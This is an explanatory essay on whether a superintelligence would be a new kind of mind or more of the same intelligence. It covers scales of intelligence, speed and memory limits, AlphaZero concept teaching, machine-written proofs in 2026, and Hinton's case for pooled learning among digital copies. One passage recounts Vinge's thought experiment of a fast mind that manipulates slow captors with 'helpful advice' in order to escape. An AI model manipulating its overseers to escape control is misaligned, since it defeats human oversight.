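# Whether superintelligence would be a different kind of mind or more of the same intelligence

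## What it means for a mind to differ in kind or in degree

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Writers on the subject usually picture it as a point on a line, with animals at the left, then an ordinary person, then a genius, and the machine somewhere further right. On this view, a superintelligence would have more of what people already have. Some critics reply that a digital mind is a different sort of thing from a brain, and others that intelligence has too many dimensions to fit on a line. Much of the argument depends on what "different" means. People use the word for three separate claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

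### The line from lizard to machine

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described an early version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby could then be built at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

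The best-known drawing of intelligence as a scale is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, starts with the everyday scale, which runs from "village idiot" to Einstein. He replaces it with a longer one that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and continues to the right. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right.

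Hofstadter objected only to the spacing, not to the order. It is hard to see how to settle the spacing, because the people who draw the line measure it in different ways. Good measures it by cost. Yudkowsky measures it by brain design, and he puts Einstein and the village idiot close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares the same gaps by cognitive performance, without any formal unit. These measures need not agree, since two brains of nearly the same design can differ enormously in how much physics they produce.

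The spacing presupposes that minds can be put in order at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model of intelligence (more plainly, the one-scale view), on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. They reject it, for reasons that belong to the dispute over how to rank minds with many abilities. But their description brings out a judgment that the drawing hides, about how to weigh breadth against skill. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and calculators beat people at arithmetic, as Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the terms of the modern debate, himself points out. Both still go to the left of the human mark because they can do so little else, and whoever places them there has already decided that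 breadth counts for more.

"Linear" in this debate describes the ranking of minds, not the speed of progress. Someone who expects AI to improve exponentially can hold the one-scale view, and in fact needs something like it, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a curve of intelligence against time requires an ordered quantity on the vertical axis. The distances between values on that axis must also be meaningful. Suppose that four systems, released a year apart, score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some test, doubling every year. If we replace each score with its base-2 logarithm, the same systems score 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is steady growth, though their order is unchanged. We therefore can't tell from a ranking alone whether progress is exponential or steady. A person who denies that minds fit on one line can still expect very fast progress in individual abilities.

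### Intelligence, AGI and superintelligence

There is no agreed definition of intelligence. In his 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean all cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-learning. For Chilson and Schwitzgebel, a being has more general intelligence the more kinds of goals it can achieve by using information, and the more kinds of environments it can do this in. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree along very many dimensions.

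Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had turned a similar idea into mathematics in 2007. Their measure gives every agent π (an agent being anything that observes and acts) a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, each with its own rule for handing out rewards. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect there. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments carry more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Nobody can calculate the score for a real system, because no procedure computes K in general. But the formula shows how a one-scale view can allow for minds with uneven abilities, since two agents with opposite strengths may end up with the same total. Someone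 who objects to this view will dispute the weights.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is a long report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind on what might come after human-level AI. Legg and Hutter are two of its fourteen authors, and it uses the Legg–Hutter score as informal grounding for the idea of a continuum of intelligence. It places artificial general intelligence, or AGI, on that continuum as a system roughly as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Others use the term differently, and Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes the fair complaint that it has become more important over the years without becoming clearer.

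Definitions of superintelligence have changed mainly in whom they compare the machine with. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote his definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which compares it with the best individual on every activity. Bostrom's 2014 book defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" allows a superintelligence to be worse than people at a few things.

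Genewein and colleagues use a much more demanding definition, in which an artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than that, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because, if they could use any tool, they might first build an ASI and give it the problem, and then no machine could pass the test. Under this definition, a system that only matched human experts across all domains would fall somewhere between AGI and ASI. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

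All of these definitions are based on performance. A system could meet every one of them while thinking much as a person does, only better, or while working in a way no psychologist would recognise. The label "superintelligence" therefore leaves open whether such a system would be a new kind of mind.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's third chapter distinguishes the ways a mind could be superintelligent. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed software copy of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his description of an emulation that runs at ten thousand times human speed, reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At that speed, a book that takes a person ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, to read would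 take 3.6 seconds.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. It does best on jobs that split into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. Companies, governments and academic fields are the obvious models. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, uses the American retailer Target as an example. When someone steals chewing gum from one of its shops, the company reacts no faster than one employee can. The company used its extra intelligence earlier, when many people spent months or years working out the procedures that put the employee there.

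That example raises a question that a participant in the reading group asked: if groups count, isn't humanity already superintelligent compared with any one person? Bostrom's definition rules this out by stipulation. In the wording of the EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* entry, a collective superintelligence must vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains, and existing organisations are current systems. Genewein and colleagues address the same difficulty by setting their threshold at large groups of experts, since a machine that outperforms the group also outperforms the individual.

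A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular cognitive ability and people who lack it. Someone with face blindness, for example, may learn to tell friends apart by hair, voice or gait, but looking at a photograph for longer does not give them the recognition that most people have at a glance.

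The three forms are good at different tasks, which Bostrom calls a difference in direct reach. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, because any one of them could eventually build the others. On this view, a fast enough team of ordinary minds would eventually invent a better mind. This long-run claim assumes that ordinary minds are capable of that invention, which is much of what is in dispute.

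### Three claims inside one phrase

Two things differ in degree when one has more or less of a capacity that both have. They differ in kind when no amount of the same capacity would produce the difference. Applying this distinction to minds requires saying which capacity is being compared. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom used "qualitative" for the advantages that machines might get from better computational architectures and learning algorithms, as opposed to more processing power and memory. By 2014, he was using "quality superintelligence" for a mind that can do tasks that people cannot. His usage had shifted from how a machine works to what it can do. One may well lead to the other, but that needs to be argued.

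It helps to keep three claims apart:

- **Workings.** The two minds have different cognitive architectures, meaning the basic operations, memory and connections by which they process information.
- **Reach.** One mind can complete tasks that the other cannot, given stated limits on time and tools.
- **Scale.** No single line from less to more intelligent has a place for both minds.

A pocket calculator works very differently from a brain. It has no neurons, and it represents numbers as patterns of voltage. These differences don't give it a wider reach than a person who has a pencil and a free afternoon, because that person can work out any sum the calculator can and do many things it never will. With only one second and no pencil, however, the person can't do some sums that the calculator can, so any claim about reach has to state its limits. Different workings also don't rule out a common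 scale. Chess ratings depend only on the results of games, so a grandmaster and a chess program can appear on the same list.

A mind can become able to do more without working differently. Bostrom's emulation runs the same operations as the brain it copies, but faster, so it can finish a thesis by a deadline that the brain would miss. Gaining abilities also doesn't prevent minds from being ranked on a single scale, because a machine that can do everything an older model does, and more, ranks above it on any sensible measure.

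Suppose two accountants have the same training and, as far as anyone can tell, the same sort of brain. Both finish every job on a list by the deadline, so they have the same reach on that list, but one is quicker at audits and the other at tax returns. We can't say which is the better accountant until someone decides how much audits matter. If that is enough to rule out a single ranking, then a single ranking can fail even between two minds of the same kind, and we can't learn anything about machines in particular from its failure.

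Even if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, some minds can still be ranked above others, and inferring otherwise is the mistake that causes the most trouble. If one mind scores 9, 8 and 7 on three skills and another scores 5, 6 and 4, the first ranks higher however the skills are weighted, provided that no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Economists and decision theorists call this dominance: being at least as good on every item compared and better on at least one. Good's ultraintelligent machine would dominate every human being by definition, and Bostrom's superintelligence comes close. A critic may therefore be right that intelligence has no natural unit and that most pairs of minds cannot be ranked, but neither point is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would outrank people.

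### How a neural network is trained and run

To assess the claim about workings, we need a specific system to compare with a brain. At present that is usually an artificial neural network, and the basic idea of how one works is simpler than the name makes it sound.

A network is a long calculation. Its input is a list of numbers, which in a language model stand for pieces of words. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing every negative number with zero, and passes the output to the next layer. A large model has many billions of weights, which hold what the model has learned.

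Training sets the network's weights, which start out more or less random. The computer feeds in a stretch of text, and the network produces a probability for each possible next piece. The training program compares these probabilities with the piece that actually came next, works out for each weight whether a small increase would have made the error larger or smaller, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

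For example, a training step might start with a network whose only weight is 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct output of 3. The network multiplies the weight by the input to get 1, so the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, which means that a slightly larger weight would reduce the error. The step moves the weight against the slope by a twentieth of the slope's size, or 0.4, which raises it to 0.9. The output is then 1.8, and the squared error falls to 1.44. Real training adjusts all the weights at once in this way, repeatedly, on a vast quantity of text.

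Later stages of training often use rewards. People or programs score the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Good guessed at something similar in 1962, when he wrote that training a brain-like machine would resemble training a baby, with demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but they do not write the resulting abilities or pick the individual weights, so finding out what a trained network is doing inside takes research.

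The weights usually stay fixed while a finished model runs. The computer uses the text so far to calculate probabilities for the next piece of text, picks a piece, adds it and repeats the process. Each running copy of the model is called an instance. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, each in a different conversation. New information from a conversation stays in that instance's working text unless someone saves it or trains a model on it.

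A phrase like "the mind of the machine" could refer to the weights, to one instance or to all the instances together, a choice that doesn't arise with people. Genewein and colleagues allow that a single ASI might consist of millions of instances. In 1962, Good wrote that if his imagined machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

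## Speed, memory and thoughts beyond human reach

A computer could outdo a person just by running faster and holding more in memory. It is harder to say whether it could think something that no person could, given any amount of time. Some writers believe that a person could differ from any other mind only in speed and memory. Others believe that some machines might be as far beyond a person as a person is beyond a dog, and that extra time would not help the person understand them.

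### Hardware ratios and reading speeds

Bostrom's 2014 estimate of what digital minds might do starts by comparing electronic components with neurons. *Superintelligence 5* reports his figures that the components run about ten million times faster and can communicate about two million times faster. The first figure compares a processor running at two billion cycles a second with a neuron that fires at most about 200 times a second. The second compares the speed of light with the speed of signals in the fastest nerve fibres, about 120 metres a second.

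The speed of a single part is a poor guide to the speed of a mind, because a brain has some 86 billion neurons working at once and so does a lot in each step. Current language models are a better guide, and their speed advantage over people in reading and writing is far smaller than ten million-fold. According to Genewein and colleagues, they can take in several books in seconds. If that means three books of 100,000 words in ten seconds, the model reads 30,000 words a second, roughly 7,000 times as fast as an ordinary reader. Writing is much slower, because a model can process all the words of a finished text in parallel but has to produce new tokens (the pieces of text it handles) one at a time. A model that produces 100 tokens a second writes about 75 words in that time, 30 times as fast as a person talks.

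The gap in memory looks just as large, though the figures for models and people measure different things. A model's context window is the amount of text it can work with at once. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of a million tokens, enough for seven or eight books. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can keep only about four separate items in mind at a time, but one of those items can be something as rich as "the French Revolution". Today's models also still handle very long texts badly, according to Genewein and colleagues.

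Taking in and giving out information slowly may even have advantages. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people do this so slowly, compared with how much their brains process, that they have to build compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can take in far more information is under less pressure to do this, so it might never learn to form such abstractions, or it might form very different ones. Genewein and colleagues answer that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, at least to some degree, but they don't claim that this settles the matter.

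### What unlimited speed would buy

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a job that consists of thinking. Take a project that lasts 100 weeks, in which the researchers spend 90 weeks thinking and 10 waiting for experiments to finish. If they think ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 weeks. If they think a thousand times faster, it takes 10.09 weeks. Even infinitely fast thinking leaves the 10 weeks of waiting, so the project as a whole can never go more than ten times faster. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

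overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here w is the share of the original time that goes on waiting, and s is the speed-up in thinking.

The share of time spent waiting can shrink, however. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments on living organisms, economies or the weather run in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough, in which case computing replaces the waiting. Choosing experiments more carefully can also reduce the waiting. If the 10 weeks consist of five two-week experiments, and careful planning shows that three of them are unnecessary, the waiting falls to 4 weeks and the ceiling rises from ten times to 25. The calculated limit is therefore firm for a fixed plan of work but much looser if the mind can change the plan.

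### The fast dog

None of this shows whether a fast mind has any thoughts that a slow one lacks. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up that question in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-like mind that simply runs fast "weak superhumanity", and he thought even this could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to an escape.

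Vinge argued that "strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He evidently expected the answer to be no, though he added that things might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. A faster dog would have more dog thoughts per hour, but no number of them would produce algebra, so something other than speed must separate dogs from people. Vinge supposed that a machine might surpass people in the way people surpass dogs.

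Dogs' brains do seem to lack something, since dogs have lived among talking people for well over ten thousand years without picking up grammar, let alone algebra. This is better evidence than the original comparison, which may be unfair to the dog. A person who spent a thousand years alone, with no language or teachers, might not arrive at algebra either, since it took many people and many generations. The argument's last step is weaker, because the fact that people can do things dogs can't is no evidence that some other mind can do things people can't.

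Vinge's essay also has an example that points the other way, in which greater speed produces a new regime. He wrote that animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people run "what if" trials in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such trials even faster to bring a change as radical as the one from animals to people.

### A person with pencil and paper

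The reply to Vinge comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing modelled calculation on a clerk who follows written rules, reading and writing one symbol at a time. He showed that a single simple machine, given the right instructions and enough paper, can carry out any calculation that any machine of this type can. In a report of 1948 he added that a person with paper, pencil, rubber and strict discipline is in effect such a universal machine. A dog is not, because nobody can get a dog to follow an arbitrary list of instructions. On this view there is a threshold between dogs and people, and people are already over it. If thinking is a form of computation, a superintelligence can take no step that a patient person could not take by hand. (The physicist Roger Penrose is among those who doubt the "if".)

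David Deutsch, another physicist, goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers and holds that they can understand anything that can be understood. Other minds could be faster or have more memory, but people can make up for both with computers. He regards the idea of truths that other minds could grasp but people never could as an appeal to the supernatural.

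Some thoughts that a person could work through in principle would take far too long in practice. Suppose a thought takes 10¹⁵ steps, about as many arithmetic operations as one AI chip in a present-day data centre performs in a second. A person who did one step a second, without sleeping, would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years. Mistakes would spoil the result long before then, since even one slip in a million steps would add up to a billion errors. A mind that ran ten million times faster would finish in about three years.

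In Bostrom's terms, that calculation is outside a person's direct reach but within their indirect reach, because people can build a chip to do it. Indirect reach is a very broad standard, since it covers everything people's tools can do, including tools designed by other tools. If people can build a superintelligence, then whatever it can reach is within their indirect reach, even if they would understand little of it. Bostrom and Deutsch therefore agree less than they seem to, because Bostrom is concerned with which jobs eventually get done and Deutsch with what a person can come to know.

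### Following the steps and understanding them

Suppose the 10¹⁵ steps lead a superintelligence to a new theory of physics, and a very long-lived clerk works through them all. Does the clerk now understand the theory? In a similar case described by the philosopher John Searle in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols, so that people outside receive sensible answers to their questions. The man understands none of it, and Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Neither view helps the universality argument much, because on both the man himself still doesn't understand.

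Deutsch's argument doesn't require the clerk to follow rules blindly. The clerk could study the record, ask what each part is for, try out explanations and drop the bad ones. If understanding is a program, and a brain with enough paper can run any program, then some state of the brain and paper amounts to understanding. It remains uncertain whether a person can get into that state by learning. Turing's mathematics shows that the clerk can execute every step, but the claim that human learning can arrive at every possible explanation is an unproved conjecture about psychology.

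The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for the opposite conjecture in 1989. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce a grasp of that property. Monkeys are closed to things that people understand, and rats to things that monkeys understand, so it would be odd if people were closed to nothing. McGinn thought people were probably closed to the property of the brain that gives rise to consciousness, though he considered it a perfectly natural property that a differently built mind might find easy to understand. Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals fails because a monkey understands neither a question about electrons nor its answer, whereas people can at least ask how brains produce consciousness. This is a good objection to McGinn's example but a weaker defence against cognitive closure in general, because if there are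 questions that people cannot even pose, nobody can give an example of one.

Limited working memory is a more concrete way closure might come about. To understand an argument, a person has to see how its parts fit together, but can hold only about four parts in mind at once. People get round this limit by grouping parts together, or "chunking". If each of four chunks contains four smaller ones, and so on, five levels cover 4⁵ = 1,024 details. Strong chess players do something like this when they remember a whole board as a few familiar groups of pieces. In experiments by William Chase and Herbert Simon in 1973, most of the strong players' advantage in recall disappeared when the pieces were placed at random.

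Chunking works when the parts inside a chunk have little to do with the parts outside it. In a system where every one of 1,024 parts affects every other, there are 523,776 pairs to track and no good way to divide them into chunks. A person could simulate such a system and get correct predictions without understanding why they are correct. A mind with a much larger working memory might understand the whole system at once. So this part of the dispute with Deutsch may depend on the world as much as on the mind, specifically on whether every truth worth knowing has an explanation that breaks into small pieces.

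### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Chess is one of the few fields where researchers have tried to teach people a superhuman machine's ideas and measured the result. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero program reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its network for ideas missing from human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles.

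They represented a concept as a vector, a list of numbers that picks out a direction among the activity values of one layer of the network. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line it preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute entries that satisfied this condition:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

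Here z⁺(t) is the layer's activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. The concept is therefore more strongly present at every step of the line AlphaZero prefers. For plans that aim to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the vectors captured familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. The researchers therefore trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remaining candidates because patterns from human games could explain them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

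Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
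| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the same bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advance left a small weakness in Black's position, which made it worth giving up the queen a few moves later for a knight and a bishop, a trade players learn to avoid. Without that advance, the sacrifice would have lost. The player who studied this concept scored zero out of four on its puzzles beforehand and two out of four afterward, and called a move from another of the puzzles useful but "not natural".

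The study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also concede that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. The human part of the study had no comparison group, and one that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions would have helped to rule this out. The study is also limited as evidence about closure, because its method kept only concepts that another network could learn from examples. It shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but it could hardly have found any that they can't. Even after teaching, the players missed more than half of the new puzzles.

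Findings from other studies of chess networks differ on how much of the machine's knowledge matches human ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be read off the network's activity, although it was trained without human games. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster strength. They recovered concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% from the deeper ones. People may still be able to learn a concept that is hard to recover with a particular method.

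### Machine-written proofs in 2026

Mathematicians can spend years on a proof, so mathematics is a better place than chess to look for thoughts that people can't have at all. In 2026, AI systems produced a series of proofs that people can check but do not yet understand. People check them using Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Software rejects any step in the code that does not follow from earlier ones, which does not require understanding the ideas.

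On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This conjecture, made in 1859, is about the zeros of a function, which determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average spacing. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, one person would need about 24 years to read it. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs within about a day, and every step passed.

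Alpöge chose the approach, but he said Claude then "far outpaced me", and he warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari, who wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". Having a proof used to mean understanding it, because the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning.

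This is not evidence that humans cannot understand the proof. Alpöge expects most of the argument to become unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route, and he has promised to write it out properly. Understanding AI also reports that mathematicians are working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that draft is correct, one person could prove the Riemann Hypothesis without its help.

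Another result from the same autumn also points towards speed and labour. In October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, the physicist who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He thinks the other half of the problem, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, is "pretty far off", because there is no comparable earlier work to build on.

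These results have not all passed the same checks. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the famous problem. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement matched. A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI compared the Yang–Mills statement with the problem and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. About a million lines of code have been published. The 1,147-page proof in ordinary language remains unpublished, and the committee does not claim to understand it fully.

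OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that smooth flow can break down in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved, though with some controversy. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that OpenAI's Lean code and its written paper do not contain the same proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the code is a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two solutions. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a stronger result, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it. By late November, no outsider had reported checking it, and a numerical certificate it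 depends on was still missing.

OpenAI also released 706 results at once in October. Many came with Lean code, which a computer can check, but people have to check the rest. Later that month it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a rotating needle can sweep out, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain searches must be. Experts had the model's output for both but were only beginning to work through it.

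### Limits on any mind

A superintelligence will face limits however fast or large it becomes. Genewein and colleagues list several, beginning with physical ones. No signal travels faster than light, so a message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds. To a mind that thinks ten million times faster than a person, that would feel like 15 days. Computation also requires energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This minimum is so low that the 20 watts on which a human brain runs would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures every second. Other physical limits restrict how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how much information a region of space can hold. All of these limits still allow for intelligence far above the human level.

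A superintelligence is likely to be limited sooner by missing information, which more thinking cannot supply. Nobody can measure the world with perfect precision, and in some systems small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

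Faster computers help little with some problems. If the best way to solve a puzzle is to try every combination of its switches, each extra switch doubles the work, so a machine ten million times faster can handle only 23 more switches in the same time. Better methods help far more than speed does, and Genewein and colleagues observe that gains in chess and other fields have come mainly from searching more cleverly. They also note that such limits often describe the worst case, and that good approximate answers may take little computation. It is also uncertain how hard the worst cases are. If OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis stands, some searches need less time than most experts had assumed.

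The limits of logic hold at any speed. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite. Kurt Gödel had shown a few years earlier that some true statements cannot be proved from any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a machine to list. These results don't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate, as Genewein and colleagues admit, because nobody knows whether those problems are anywhere near the limits.

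Logic does bear on the gap between larger and smaller minds, however, because some short theorems have only very long proofs. Suppose a computable rule gave, for provable statements of each length, a maximum length for their shortest proofs. A program could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no program can do this for a system as rich as arithmetic, so there is no such rule. Whatever computable limit we set for statements of each length, some theorem has no proof within it. New axioms can shorten particular proofs, but the same argument then applies to the larger system. Some theorems will therefore have proofs too long for a person but not for a larger mind, and others will have proofs too long for any mind that fits in the universe.

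## Copying, pooled learning and editing in digital minds

The strongest argument that digital systems differ from people in kind starts from the fact that they can copy what they know into one another, which no person has ever done. Greater speed and memory would be differences of degree, since people already vary in both. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the standard method for training neural networks and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has done the most to spread this argument.

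### Mortal and immortal computation

Computer engineers keep software separate from hardware, so a program gives the same results on any suitable machine. Hinton (2023) points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that this makes a trained network immortal. If someone destroys the machine but keeps the weights, the network can run again on another. He contrasts this with mortal computation, a term from his 2022 paper on the forward-forward learning algorithm. What a mortal computer has learned depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware and is lost when that hardware fails.

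Mortal computation is attractive because it could save a lot of energy. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplication. A digital chip needs roughly 16 × 16 = 256 single-bit operations to multiply two 16-bit numbers, and it uses enough power to make each bit clearly a 0 or a 1. An analog circuit can multiply two numbers with one component. If the input is a voltage and the weight is a conductance (a measure of how easily current flows), the current through the component is their product, and currents that meet on a wire add up.

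No two components are manufactured exactly alike. Suppose one that should have a conductance of 2 has 1.8 instead. A network that learns on this chip will adjust its other weights to make up for the shortfall. If an engineer copies the settings to a second chip with a different faulty component, they will still compensate for the first chip's fault and leave the second chip's fault uncorrected.

A brain's connections also suit only its own neurons and would be useless in another skull. An analog AI would be mortal too, so the distinction between mortal and immortal computation is not the same as the one between living things and machines. Some researchers would accept mortality in exchange for cheaper AI. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), which develops Hinton's method further, describes a trade-off in which engineers could no longer copy a program to millions of machines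 but could cut energy use substantially.

A mortal computer can still pass on what it knows if a younger one learns to imitate its outputs. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process". Digital networks can also learn this way. In distillation, which he and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, a small network learns to match the probabilities that a large one gives to every possible answer. These probabilities contain more information than the most likely answer alone. A network that labels a photograph as a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, from which the small network can learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot.

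For most of his career, Hinton expected AI to become smarter as it became more like the brain. He changed his mind because digital systems can pool what they learn. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* quotes him describing this ability as a "thing that's much better than our brains".

### How copies pool what they learn

Pooled learning starts with identical copies of a network on many machines. Each copy processes different data and calculates the change in its weights that would reduce its errors. The machines average these changes, and every copy applies the average, so the copies stay identical.

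Take the one-weight network from the earlier example, with its weight of 0.5 and the same rule for adjusting it. Suppose that three copies see one example each:

| Copy | Input | Correct output | Error at 0.5 | Change calculated | Error at 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 4.00 | +0.40 | 3.10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| C | 3 | 1.2 | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.44 |

The average change is +0.12, so every copy moves to 0.62. The total error falls from 4.34 to 3.68, although copy C now does worse on its own example.

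OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean opinion piece whose title means roughly "Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?", objects to Hinton that training on one copy's data may raise a weight while training on another's lowers it. The objection is weak because the same conflict occurs in a single network whenever two training examples require opposite changes to a weight, and averaging is the usual compromise.

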